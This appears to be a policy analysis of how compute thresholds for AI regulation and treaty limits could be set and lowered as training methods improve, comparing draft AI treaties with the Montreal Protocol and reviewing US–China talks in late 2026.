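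One forecast, based on a thousand simulations with varying assumptions, was that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028 (90% interval), with a median of 165. The median for the end of 2025 was 45. For a threshold of 10^26, the forecast was 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028, with a median of 81.

Kumar and Manning's forecast is less certain than its tested intervals might make it seem. They checked their method against the number of models released from 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within the predicted range. But they had used data from the same years to build the method, so the test was not independent. Their database also includes only notable models, so the median forecasts are probably too low, particularly for smaller models.

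The forecast also does not give the number of models that the EU would regulate. Some developers may release models only outside the EU, and the law may not treat image and video generators as general-purpose, but companies that modify existing models could add to the number. These details have little effect on the basic trend. If the largest training runs keep growing, more developers will pass any fixed threshold every year.

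Lowering the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would bring many more models above it. In the database that Kumar and Manning used, 4 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023, 19 had exceeded 10^24 and 54 had exceeded 10^23. If the EU had lowered its threshold threefold a year from mid-2024 to keep up with algorithmic progress, the threshold would be about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2026. The K2-Horizon 7B model, which can run on a personal computer, would then exceed it.

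Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could hire more staff and reduce the duties for less risky models, or exclude some models. Lighter duties seem better when a model is above the threshold but clearly behind the most capable ones. Raising the threshold for everyone would also remove supervision from models as capable as those the law was written to cover.

### Thresholds relative to the largest model

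A threshold could instead rise automatically with the largest training run. For example, the law might cover every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would give regulators a fairly steady workload, although the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35.

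The table compares three ways of setting a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP. It assumes that g is 3 and that the largest run starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fourfold a year, the lower end of the historical range that Kumar and Manning cite. The third column gives the effective compute of a model just below the threshold, relative to first-year methods.

| Rule | Threshold after three years (FLOP) | Effective compute just below it (FLOP) | Number of new models covered each year |
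|---|---|---|---|
| Lower it as methods improve | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^25 | Rises fastest |
| Leave it unchanged | 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | Rises |
| Keep it at a tenth of the largest run | 6.4 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^28 | Stays roughly constant |

After three years, a threshold tied to the largest training run would be about 1,700 times higher than one lowered to account for better training methods. A model just below it would have about 1,700 times the effective compute of one just below the original threshold. A relative threshold therefore keeps the number of regulated models stable by leaving much more capable models unregulated.

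Whether a relative threshold is acceptable depends on the risk. It works well if the aim is to study new abilities where they first appear, because regulators should then concentrate on the largest models. It may also be enough if society learns to defend itself against the abilities of older models. But if a model is dangerous because it can help someone make a biological weapon, it remains dangerous after another company trains a larger one. Drafters then need a threshold based on absolute capability.

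A relative threshold also makes it harder for developers to know in advance whether it will cover a training run. Kumar and Manning suggest updating the threshold at regular intervals, such as every three months, based on the largest model at the start of each period. Developers would then know the current threshold, but many training runs last long enough for it to change before they finish.

One very large and inefficient training run, such as the one that produced Grok 3, could raise the threshold for everyone. Regulators could avoid depending on a single model by averaging the compute used in the several largest runs. They would still need accurate compute figures, which developers rarely publish.

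Under a treaty that capped training, tying a threshold to the largest run would do little to counter efficiency gains. Once the largest run stopped growing, the threshold would in effect be fixed. Officials would need a separate rule for lowering it to maintain the same protection as methods improved.

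## Rules for lowering a limit in the draft AI treaties

A government can change its own computing threshold, but states bound by a treaty limit may disagree about lowering it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found broad agreement that limits would need periodic revision as algorithms improve. The proposals differ over who revises the limit and how quickly, and most leave open what happens if states cannot agree.

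There are four basic ways to lower a limit:

- States meet at regular intervals and negotiate a new number.
- An expert body changes the number, but governments can veto the change.
- The treaty lists future reductions and their dates.
- A formula lowers the limit automatically as measured efficiency improves.

The existing drafts rely on the first two.

### Review conferences

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, would ban AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulate those above 10^21 FLOP. The parties would meet in Geneva a year after the treaty took effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the ban's threshold. Miotti and Wasil write in the draft that dangerous systems will need less compute over time because of better algorithms and discoveries such as new prompting techniques.

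The draft has no voting rule for these meetings and does not specify what happens if they end without agreement, though presumably the old limit would stay in force. The parties also promise to negotiate over creating an international agency that would take over adjusting both thresholds. Until the agency existed, any reduction would depend on the conference. The agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

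The draft by Scher and colleagues also includes a review conference, but only every three years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is reviewed every five years, and they chose a shorter interval because AI changes quickly. They suggest that even three years may be too long. The table shows how much the compute needed for a given capability would fall between reviews.

| Time between reviews | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
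|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 year | 3-fold | 10-fold | 60-fold |
| 3 years | 27-fold | 1,000-fold | 216,000-fold |

According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler recommend revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. That would keep the loss between revisions to about a factor of two even at g = 60, but heads of delegation are unlikely to meet six times a year to renegotiate a threshold.

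A conference could compensate for long intervals between meetings by setting each limit low enough to remain safe until the end of the period. If 10^24 FLOP were the highest safe level today and g were 3, a conference that met every year would set the limit at 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and one that met every three years would set it at 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Less frequent meetings therefore lead to either weaker protection at the end of each period or a stricter limit than necessary at the start.

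### Expert bodies and vetoes

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the coalition's technical body can propose new thresholds at any time, so routine changes do not depend on the conference. Its director-general can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. This emergency power also covers the size limit for unmonitored chip clusters, which is useful because that limit and the ceiling on training runs have to fall together.

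An emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

In 30 days, the compute needed for a given capability falls by only about 9% at g = 3 and 17% at g = 10. The emergency power is therefore most useful after a sudden discovery. If someone invented a method that saved as much compute as the transformer, a factor of 7.2, the director-general could cut the ceiling the same day from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The two governments would then have a month to decide whether to keep the new ceiling. If either refused, the ceiling would return to 10^24 FLOP, although the new method would still exist. The draft doesn't specify whether the director-general could issue the same order again.

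An emergency reduction under the MIRI draft ends unless both governments actively support it. In the EU, by contrast, a change the European Commission makes to the AI Act threshold takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects in time.

Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as a safeguard because it makes the agreement resistant to short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. It does protect against open attempts to raise the ceiling, but a government that wants more capable AI can instead veto reductions and wait for algorithms to improve. At g = 3, blocking reductions for two years weakens protection as much as raising the ceiling ninefold.

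The veto may still be necessary, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let an international official restrict its AI industry without its consent. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that few governments have to agree. The director-general also has some independence, since the council decides by consensus and so no single member could remove the director-general. But the term lasts only four years, and a director-general who wanted a second would need both governments' support.

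Aguirre's procedure is much less detailed. His plan starts with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, and an international agency would set later limits in discussion with the signatories. The agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that were safe, for example if developers could provide provable safety guarantees. Aguirre sets no interval for reviews, and he doesn't explain how the agency would decide if the signatories disagreed.

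He cites a study which found that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and warns that a limit would not be useful for long if the most capable systems improved as quickly. At that rate, the agency would have to cut the limit from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP within 7.5 years to maintain the same protection.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) starts with a limit of 10^25 FLOP, which a regularly convened panel of experts would revise. It points to the EU's procedure as a model for quick changes and suggests using capability tests to choose each new limit. No other draft explains how to choose the new number.

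| Draft | Initial limit on a training run | Who can change it | When | If states disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 FLOP | Conference of the parties, later an agency | At least once a year | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | At any time, with emergency changes taking effect at once | The old limit stays or returns |
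| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | International agency, in discussion with signatories | When necessary | Not specified |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Expert panel | Regularly | Not specified |

The highest initial limit is 1,000 times the lowest, a gap that would take 6.3 years of reductions to close at g = 3. Miotti has proposed both extremes. Koopmanschap and Barten list a limit of 10^27 FLOP for his later plan, *A Narrow Path*. Other proposals fall in between. For example, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and let only a joint international laboratory develop models between 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If an initial limit were 1,000 times too high, even a perfect procedure for lowering it would do little good for several years.

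### Fixed timetables

In a 2023 essay for *Time* magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the coming years to compensate for more efficient algorithms, but he did not propose a starting number or a rate. None of the four drafts has a numerical timetable in its revision clauses. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability, but they use it to justify restricting research, not to schedule reductions in the limit.

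A timetable could be simple. Let C₀ be the first limit and r the factor by which it falls each year. After t years, the limit is

C = C₀ / r^t

and the effective compute of the largest lawful run, measured in the methods of the first year, is

E = C₀ × (g / r)^t

If r equals g, the reductions exactly offset better methods and E stays constant. A limit that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold a year would reach 10^22 FLOP after 4.2 years. It would have to reach that level in two years to keep pace with g = 10, and in about 13 months to keep pace with g = 60.

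The next table shows what happens if drafters choose r = 3 but methods improve at a different rate, g. If restrictions on research worked, g might be 1.5.

| Year | Limit (FLOP) | Effective compute at g = 1.5 | At g = 3 | At g = 10 | At g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
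| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^27 |

If the true value of g is 10, the limit is 37 times too high after three years. If g is 1.5, the limit is eight times too low by then, so it forbids harmless models.

A timetable that is too slow still helps. Suppose again that a dangerous capability needs 10^27 FLOP with first-year methods. At g = 10, a fixed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would last three years. With threefold annual reductions, the time to failure is

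t = ln(1,000) / ln(10/3)

or 5.7 years. But inspectors probably couldn't enforce the later reductions. Even if they could find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, smaller ones could still do about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, and the timetable would reach that level after 2.7 years. If officials stopped there, the limit would fail after about 4.3 years. The last reductions on the schedule would therefore exist mostly on paper.

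A faster timetable of tenfold annual reductions would lower the limit to 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 1.3 years. If g were 3, the limit would then be about five times stricter than necessary, and officials would already be close to banning runs they could not detect. Drafters should therefore choose a final level as well as a rate, and decide what other controls will apply once the limit reaches that level.

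The main advantage of a timetable is that it makes reductions the default. A state that objected to the next cut would have to persuade the others to stop it, whereas under the MIRI draft it could veto the cut. Developers would also know in advance what limit would apply at the end of a long training run.

The main disadvantage of a timetable is that states have to agree on r before they know g. Scher and Thiergart warn that automated AI research could make algorithms improve even faster, partly because developers can use each discovery in their next training run. A timetable based on past progress could then lower the limit too slowly just when reductions mattered most, whereas an expert body could respond to the faster progress.

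### Limits tied to measured efficiency

An automatic formula would replace the assumed rate with a measurement. Officials would choose a fixed level of performance on a set of tests and find the least compute that current methods need to reach it. Let R₀ be that amount at the start and R the amount now. The efficiency index is

I = R₀ / R

and the limit becomes C₀ / I. If a reference model took 10^23 FLOP in the first year and an equally capable one takes 2.5 × 10^22 a year later, the index has risen from 1 to 4. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would then fall to 2.5 × 10^23.

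No draft contains such a formula, but Al Ramiah and colleagues propose something close to one. They would adjust the threshold when capability tests showed that a model had reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. They reject capability tests as the main trigger for a ban because nobody can test for every danger that an advanced system might pose. Measuring efficiency is easier because the tests only have to track general ability consistently. They do not specify which tests to use, and they recommend a substantial safety margin until testing improves.

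#### Retraining reference models

The technical body could measure R itself. It would train models of several sizes with the methods of the first year, then repeat this every few months with the best methods it knew of. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so one of 10^22 FLOP should cost about $10,000. Using the same tests and staff each time would avoid many of the problems in historical estimates of g.

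Small runs would miss some of the progress, however, because certain methods save more compute at larger scales, so officials would have to include some runs close to the ceiling. They would also need skilled researchers to tune each new method well, since a poorly tuned run would make the index too low. The laboratory would collect the most efficient training methods in the world, which the MIRI draft tries to keep from spreading, so it would be an obvious target for spies.

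#### Using monitored runs

Officials could instead calculate the index from the runs monitored under the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues already intend to use these runs as a warning of better methods. Developers' reports on the runs would give officials reliable compute figures, which researchers estimating g today mostly lack.

But the index would leave out any method that officials had not approved for these runs. An inefficient first model could also distort the index, as Grok 3 did in the estimates of catch-up progress. If the first model to reach some score used ten times more compute than necessary, the index could jump tenfold with the next model without any real advance. Officials could reduce this problem by averaging over many models and several levels of performance.

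#### Disputes, gaming and delay

States could disagree about the index even if nobody cheated. Ho and colleagues analysed the same collection of benchmark scores in different ways and got central estimates for g of 2.7 and 9. If one state adopted the lower rate and another the higher, their preferred limits would differ by a factor of 37 after three years. A treaty would therefore have to fix the tests and the method of calculation in advance, and provide a way to replace tests once models score close to the maximum.

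Developers would also have reasons to manipulate the index. Those that wanted a high limit could keep their best methods out of monitored runs or train models to do badly on the official tests. A single company would gain little from this if its competitors submitted honest results, because the index depends on the most efficient models. But a government could order all of its companies to hold back. A state that was behind might instead want the limit to fall quickly, and its developers could train small models for the tests to make methods look more efficient than they were. Secret tests that officials changed often would make this harder.

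An index based on training compute also misses gains from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists, for example, the technique of having a model generate many answers and keeping the best. Officials could fix the amount of inference per test, which would make results comparable but hide such gains. If they allowed unlimited inference, the index would partly reflect how much they spent on testing.

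The index would always lag behind the best methods, because officials have to learn of a method before they can measure it. If the published figure is d years out of date and a secret project's methods are m times as efficient as the best known ones, the limit is too high for that project by a factor of

g^d × m

With g = 10, a delay of six months and secret methods twice as efficient, this comes to 6.3. Drafters could allow for it by dividing the limit by a fixed safety margin. A margin of 10 would cover this example but would also forbid nine-tenths of the compute that developers could use if the index were accurate.

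#### When efficiency gains overstate the danger

Even a perfect index might lower the limit too quickly. Heim and Koessler point out that efficiency gains determine only the fastest rate at which a threshold might have to fall. Regulators may also learn that models of a certain size are less risky than they had thought, which would be a reason to raise the threshold. An automatic formula cannot take this into account.

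Officials would therefore need some power to override the formula. If either the United States or China could stop a reduction, the veto problem would return. A treaty could instead require both countries to agree before slowing the reductions, while letting the technical body speed them up if the index rose faster than expected. A timetable could also keep the limit falling at an agreed minimum rate while the parties argued about the measurements.

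### Adjusting reporting thresholds for efficiency

Regulators could apply the same idea to reporting thresholds such as the 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110. A developer using standard methods would report any run above that amount. A developer whose methods were e times as efficient would report a run of C operations if

C × e > 10^26

so a company with methods four times as efficient would have to report runs above 2.5 × 10^25. This would stop developers from avoiding the duty by reaching the same capability with less compute.

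Each developer would then have its own threshold, with the same problems of measurement and trade secrets as any limit written in effective compute. If companies estimated their own efficiency, they would benefit from underestimating it. The regulator would also have to update the definition of "standard methods" as the rest of the industry caught up.

Complex rules are harder to enforce, and for a reporting threshold the extra accuracy may not justify that difficulty. If the aim is only to learn about the most powerful models at any given time, a simple number that regulators revise occasionally is probably good enough.

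The case for adjusting the limit is stronger for a ban, because an outdated number could let someone lawfully build the system that the treaty is meant to prevent. Officials could also avoid most of the complexity by calculating one index for the whole industry and publishing a single limit in FLOP every few months. Developers and inspectors would only have to compare each training run with that limit, as they would under a fixed cap. Getting governments to accept the calculation would be the difficult part.

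## How states might agree to reductions: the Montreal Protocol as a test case

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members agreed on numerical limits and tightened them twice in the next five years, under rules that could bind even a state that had voted against the change. A compute treaty would need a similar way to keep lowering its limits, but it would lack several conditions that helped the ozone treaty succeed.

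### The first timetable and two accelerations

The main chemicals the protocol covered were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. A state's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports, weighted by how much each chemical damages the ozone layer. HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the British government's printed edition, contains the original timetable for the five main CFCs. From July 1989, a state's yearly consumption could not exceed its 1986 level. The limit would fall to 80% of that level in July 1993 and to 50% in July 1998.

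In June 1990, the parties met in London and agreed to end CFC consumption by 2000. HMSO's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991) shows that they also dropped the 20% cut due in 1993 and promised a 1992 review aimed at speeding up the phase-out. They kept that promise in Copenhagen in November 1992 and brought the end date up to 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. The new dates appear in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The table gives the limit on CFC consumption under each timetable, as a percentage of the 1986 level.

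| Year | Original timetable (1987) | London (1990) | Copenhagen (1992) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The early limits were too weak. Full compliance with the 1987 and 1990 rules would only have slowed the build-up of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *20 Questions*, a guide from the US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA. The Copenhagen changes were the first projected to bring a decline. By the end of 2010, yearly production of all the controlled chemicals had fallen from more than 1.8 million tonnes to about 45,000, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

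The original timetable lowered the CFC limit by a factor of only about 1.08 a year, while a compute limit has to fall threefold each year to offset algorithmic progress at g = 3. The Copenhagen timetable was briefly fast enough, with a fourfold cut at the start of 1994. But the CFC cuts ended when the limit reached zero, while a compute limit would have to keep falling for as long as methods improved. The parties would therefore have to sustain their agreement through many more reductions.

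### Adjustments and amendments

The treaty required the parties to assess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each assessment, they had to appoint panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics. The panels reported their conclusions, but the governments decided what to do about them.

The parties could then change the rules in two ways. An adjustment changes the amounts or dates for chemicals the treaty already covers, and it binds every party. An amendment can add new chemicals or change the treaty's procedures, but it binds only the states that ratify it. In London, the parties used an adjustment to speed up the original CFC cuts and an amendment to add other chemicals. The adjustment took effect in March 1991, but the amendment needed ratifications and did not take effect until August 1992. Almost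 a year later, 65 states had ratified it.

In a compute treaty, lowering the run cap would be an adjustment. Adding a holdings cap or a limit on inference would be an amendment, which would not bind states that refused to ratify it. The original treaty should therefore contain every limit that may need to be lowered later, including the maximum size of unmonitored clusters and the limit on further training of older models.

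#### The voting rule

The parties had to try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they failed, two-thirds of the parties present and voting could adopt it, provided that they accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. According to UNEP, the London Amendment replaced the consumption condition with a requirement that the two-thirds include a majority of the developing countries covered by the treaty's special rules and a majority of the other parties.

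A compute treaty that weighted votes by chip ownership would favour the United States. A state with more than half of the parties' chips could block any reduction alone, but a state with a tenth of them could not, so China would be unlikely to accept this rule. Requiring separate majorities from different groups of states would protect more interests, but it would need a large membership. Scher and colleagues propose a council that starts with two members, so a two-thirds majority would require both. Their draft allows the council to grow, and majority voting could make a difference only after it does.

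#### The time a change takes

The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. The change normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice of the decision. A proposal therefore normally takes at least a year to come into effect, and in one year a compute limit would weaken by a factor of g.

The delay mattered little for CFCs because the parties voted well before the cuts were due. The London adjustment took effect almost four years before its first new cut, and the Copenhagen adjustment about three months before its own. A compute treaty could use a similarly slow procedure if states voted on reductions well in advance, but it would need emergency powers to respond to an unexpected discovery.

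### The grace period and the fund

The original treaty let a developing country delay each cut by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year and stayed below that level during the delay. Factories elsewhere could make some extra CFCs for these countries until 2010, under the consolidated text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

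The London revisions added a fund. According to NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*, richer countries paid into it to make the faster phase-out fair to poorer ones, which received technical help and access to replacement chemicals through the fund. States also faced pressure to join, because members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect.

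The protocol's trade restrictions would be easy to copy for AI, since so few factories make AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose denying chips to states outside the agreement and offering members security and access to computing for permitted uses. A long grace period would be much more dangerous for AI than for ozone. Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so delays by countries that use few ozone-depleting chemicals do limited harm. A compute limit has to stop every dangerous training run, and a single exempt state could host a run banned everywhere else. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year (g = 3), a state that kept a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for ten years could reach an effective compute of 6 × 10^28 FLOP.

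### Where the comparison breaks down

Chemical companies could replace CFCs with other products, so innovation made it easier to comply with the Montreal Protocol. Efficiency gains in AI also help developers comply with a compute limit, because better methods let them train an equally capable model with less compute. But the same gains make it easier to break the limit in secret. Sharing efficient training methods would therefore help every potential violator, whereas sharing replacements for CFCs reduced the demand for CFCs.

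States could also count what they were limiting. Each party reports its yearly production, imports and exports to the secretariat, and factories and shipments leave evidence that others can check. Inspectors can count chips in a similar way, but the right cap on compute per training run also depends on the best training methods, which a company can keep secret. Governments also cannot withdraw a method the way they can make a chemical scarcer by ending its production.

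The parties to the Montreal Protocol could start with weak limits and tighten them as the evidence improved because later cuts still helped, even though the delay caused additional damage. If a compute limit is too weak for five years, somebody may train a dangerous model and copy it, and lowering the limit afterwards would not eliminate the copies.

The choice of baseline is more useful as a precedent. Each state measured its cuts against its consumption in 1986, the year before the treaty was signed, so it could not raise its allowance by consuming more after signing. The same approach would suit a holdings cap, since Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips. But the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a baseline only a year old could require states to give up about two-thirds of what they had. The ozone negotiators let some states add the output of factories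 they were already building to their baseline, and owners of half-built data centres would surely ask for the same.

### Why a state might block a reduction

Suppose two states are considering a cut in the run cap. State A values the extra safety at 10 and the AI work it would lose at 4. State B values the safety at 5 and the lost work at 8. Together they would gain 15 and lose 12, so the cut is worthwhile overall, but B would be worse off by 3. If each state has a veto, B will block the cut.

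B may also block a cut that it wants. If B knows that A would pay up to 6 for it, B can refuse until A offers something. As methods improve, the states must negotiate repeatedly, and B can demand payment each time.

#### Secret methods

A state with better secret methods knows that the limit is too high, but explaining why would reveal its lead. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and the leading state has a method four times as efficient as the best public one. The table shows how much compute the best public method would need to match each state's largest lawful run, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

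| What happens | Leading state | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The leader stays silent and the cap stays the same | 4 | 1 |
| The leader asks for a fourfold cut without explaining, and the rival agrees | 1 | 0.25 |
| The leader publishes the method and both agree to a fourfold cut | 1 | 1 |
| The leader publishes the method and the rival blocks the cut | 4 | 4 |

Even if the leader would prefer a lower cap, it has good reasons to stay silent. The rival is unlikely to accept an unexplained cut to a quarter of its former limit, and asking for one suggests that the leader has found a more efficient training method. If the leader publishes the method, it loses its lead, and if the rival then blocks the cut, both states can lawfully train models with four times the effective compute.

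#### Unequal costs

A reduction matters most to developers who work just below the limit. For example, training the K2-Horizon 7B model took about 10^24 FLOP. If the limit fell to a third of that, its developers could no longer repeat the run with the same methods, but a state whose largest runs took 10^23 FLOP would lose nothing.

Better methods can make up for the lower cap, but only for developers who have them. If the cap falls threefold in a year to match g = 3, a developer still using last year's methods is limited to a third of its former effective compute per run. States with weaker research would therefore have the most reason to object, especially if the treaty also restricted the publication of new methods.

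#### Older models

People could keep using models trained before the agreement, so a reduction would require less sacrifice but also achieve less. A state could reasonably question whether so small a gain justifies giving up new models.

The ozone treaty had a similar gap, because its limits did not cover chemicals already inside manufactured products such as refrigerators. That gap closed as the refrigerators wore out, whereas people can copy an AI model indefinitely. The gap in a compute treaty would close only once models trained under the cap became as capable as those trained before it, and by then lowering the cap would be urgent.

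### Limits that fall unless states agree to hold them

The original Montreal Protocol made its largest cut the default. Consumption would fall to 50% in 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise. This made the cut harder to stop than under an earlier negotiating draft in UNEP's records, which would have let states accounting for only half of global consumption stop it.

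Under a default of this kind, B would have to offer A something in return for delaying a cut, because it could not simply veto one. Scholefield and colleagues describe Miotti and Wasil's argument that developers should have to show that their models are safe, instead of regulators having to show that the models are dangerous. A falling limit would place a similar burden on governments that want to delay a cut.

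States might also find it easier to accept such a timetable at the start, when none knows who will be ahead in five years, than when a particular cut is due and each government knows what it would lose.

However, the default cannot keep a state in the treaty. Suppose that membership is worth 10 to B before any cuts, and each cut reduces that value by 3. B would accept three cuts, which reduce the value to 1, but would be better off leaving than accepting a fourth. The ozone treaty gives little evidence of how states behave in this position, because the parties replaced the 50% cut with a stricter one eight years before it was due and never had to decide whether to stop it.

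### Starting low and relaxing later

States could avoid most of these negotiations by starting with a limit well below the level they consider safe. Better algorithms would gradually use up the margin, and a veto would help because either state could block the other from raising the limit early. This approach also suits a danger that cannot be reversed.

Enforcement restricts how much time this can gain. If 10^24 FLOP is safe today and inspectors cannot reliably enforce a cap below about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, the limit can start no lower than one-twentieth of the safe level. That margin lasts 2.7 years at g = 3 and 1.3 years at g = 10. After that, the states would need some other form of control.

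Starting with a very low limit also makes the treaty harder to sign, because states would have to make most of their sacrifices immediately. They would have to trust the others to agree to relax the limit if it proved too strict. A state with a large collection of older models might be willing to keep the limit low, since its competitors could not train new ones to catch up.

### Paying for consent

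In the example with A and B, any payment between 3 and 6 would leave both states better off. But only B knows its real loss. If B claims to lose 12 instead of 8, it will ask for at least 7, which is more than A will pay, and the deal will fail.

The ozone fund reduced this problem by paying for specified extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The handbook lists these costs and the criteria for choosing projects. Officials can check the price of new equipment for a refrigerator factory, but they cannot audit the value of an AI model that a company was not allowed to train.

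Payment in kind might work better than money. States could offer access to finished models or to monitored computing for medical research, which would replace some of what the other side lost. Offering more chips would be riskier, because the recipient could use them for forbidden training if the agreement collapsed. Offering better training methods would defeat the purpose of the cut.

### A neutral measuring body

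The leading state could disclose a secret method in confidence to an independent body, which would then lower the cap without publishing the reason (the second row of the table of secret methods). This would give the world a safer limit while letting the leader keep its relative advantage.

The rival would still learn something from a sudden fourfold cut. The body could reveal less by changing the cap only on fixed dates and combining several sources of evidence. It would also need a reputation for fairness, because the rival would have to accept a stricter limit based on evidence it could not see.

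The leader would still have little incentive to disclose its method. By staying silent, it could lawfully do a run with four times the effective compute and avoid the risk that the body's staff would leak the method. A measuring body would therefore be better at settling disputes about public progress than at discovering secret progress. The ozone panels had an easier task because scientists could measure the chemicals in the atmosphere as well as read what governments reported.

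### For and against a veto

A veto would make the United States and China more willing to join a compute treaty. It also makes sense because the treaty would depend heavily on each state letting inspectors into its data centres. Outvoting a major power might achieve little, because that state could stop cooperating or leave, and then use its chips for forbidden runs.

A veto also protects states from mistakes. Estimates of g differ so widely that a government may honestly believe a proposed cut is much too large. A rival might support an excessive cut because it would do more damage to others than to itself.

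However, blocking reductions while methods improve has the same effect as raising the cap, and a state with secret methods gains the most from it.

Giving each state a veto over changes in the intended level of protection would make more sense than giving it a veto over every change in the numerical limit. Raising the effective limit, or adding a new kind of restriction, would require both states' consent. Reductions that only offset measured algorithmic progress would go ahead unless both states agreed to stop them. The states would still have to agree on how to measure progress, but they could do that once, before they knew which state a given measurement would favour.

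### US–China talks and the pacing proposals in late 2026

As of December 2026, the United States and China have not announced any agreement to limit compute. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

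The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must be involved in any major military operation. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

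The United States does restrict China's compute, but through its own export rules. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence. In November, the Commerce Department also tightened controls on chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. These rules do not limit American companies' own compute. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead, which is hard to reconcile with an equal cap on both countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs among the issues still unresolved.

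Proposals from the AI industry focus on the pace of development. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools could help enforce a compute limit, but the letter does not propose one.

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, outlines legislation for the leading AI companies. The measures include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these is a run cap or a holdings cap, and Amodei opposes a general pause. Blocking a training run could have the same effect as a run cap in a particular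 case, but officials would base the decision on risk instead of a fixed number of FLOP.

Better methods do not shorten a waiting period, which gives it an advantage over a fixed limit in FLOP. Officials would still have to decide when a model was "much stronger" than the last, and other states would still have to agree to the wait. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States could pause alone for only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Two or three such waits would use up that lead unless China imposed them too.
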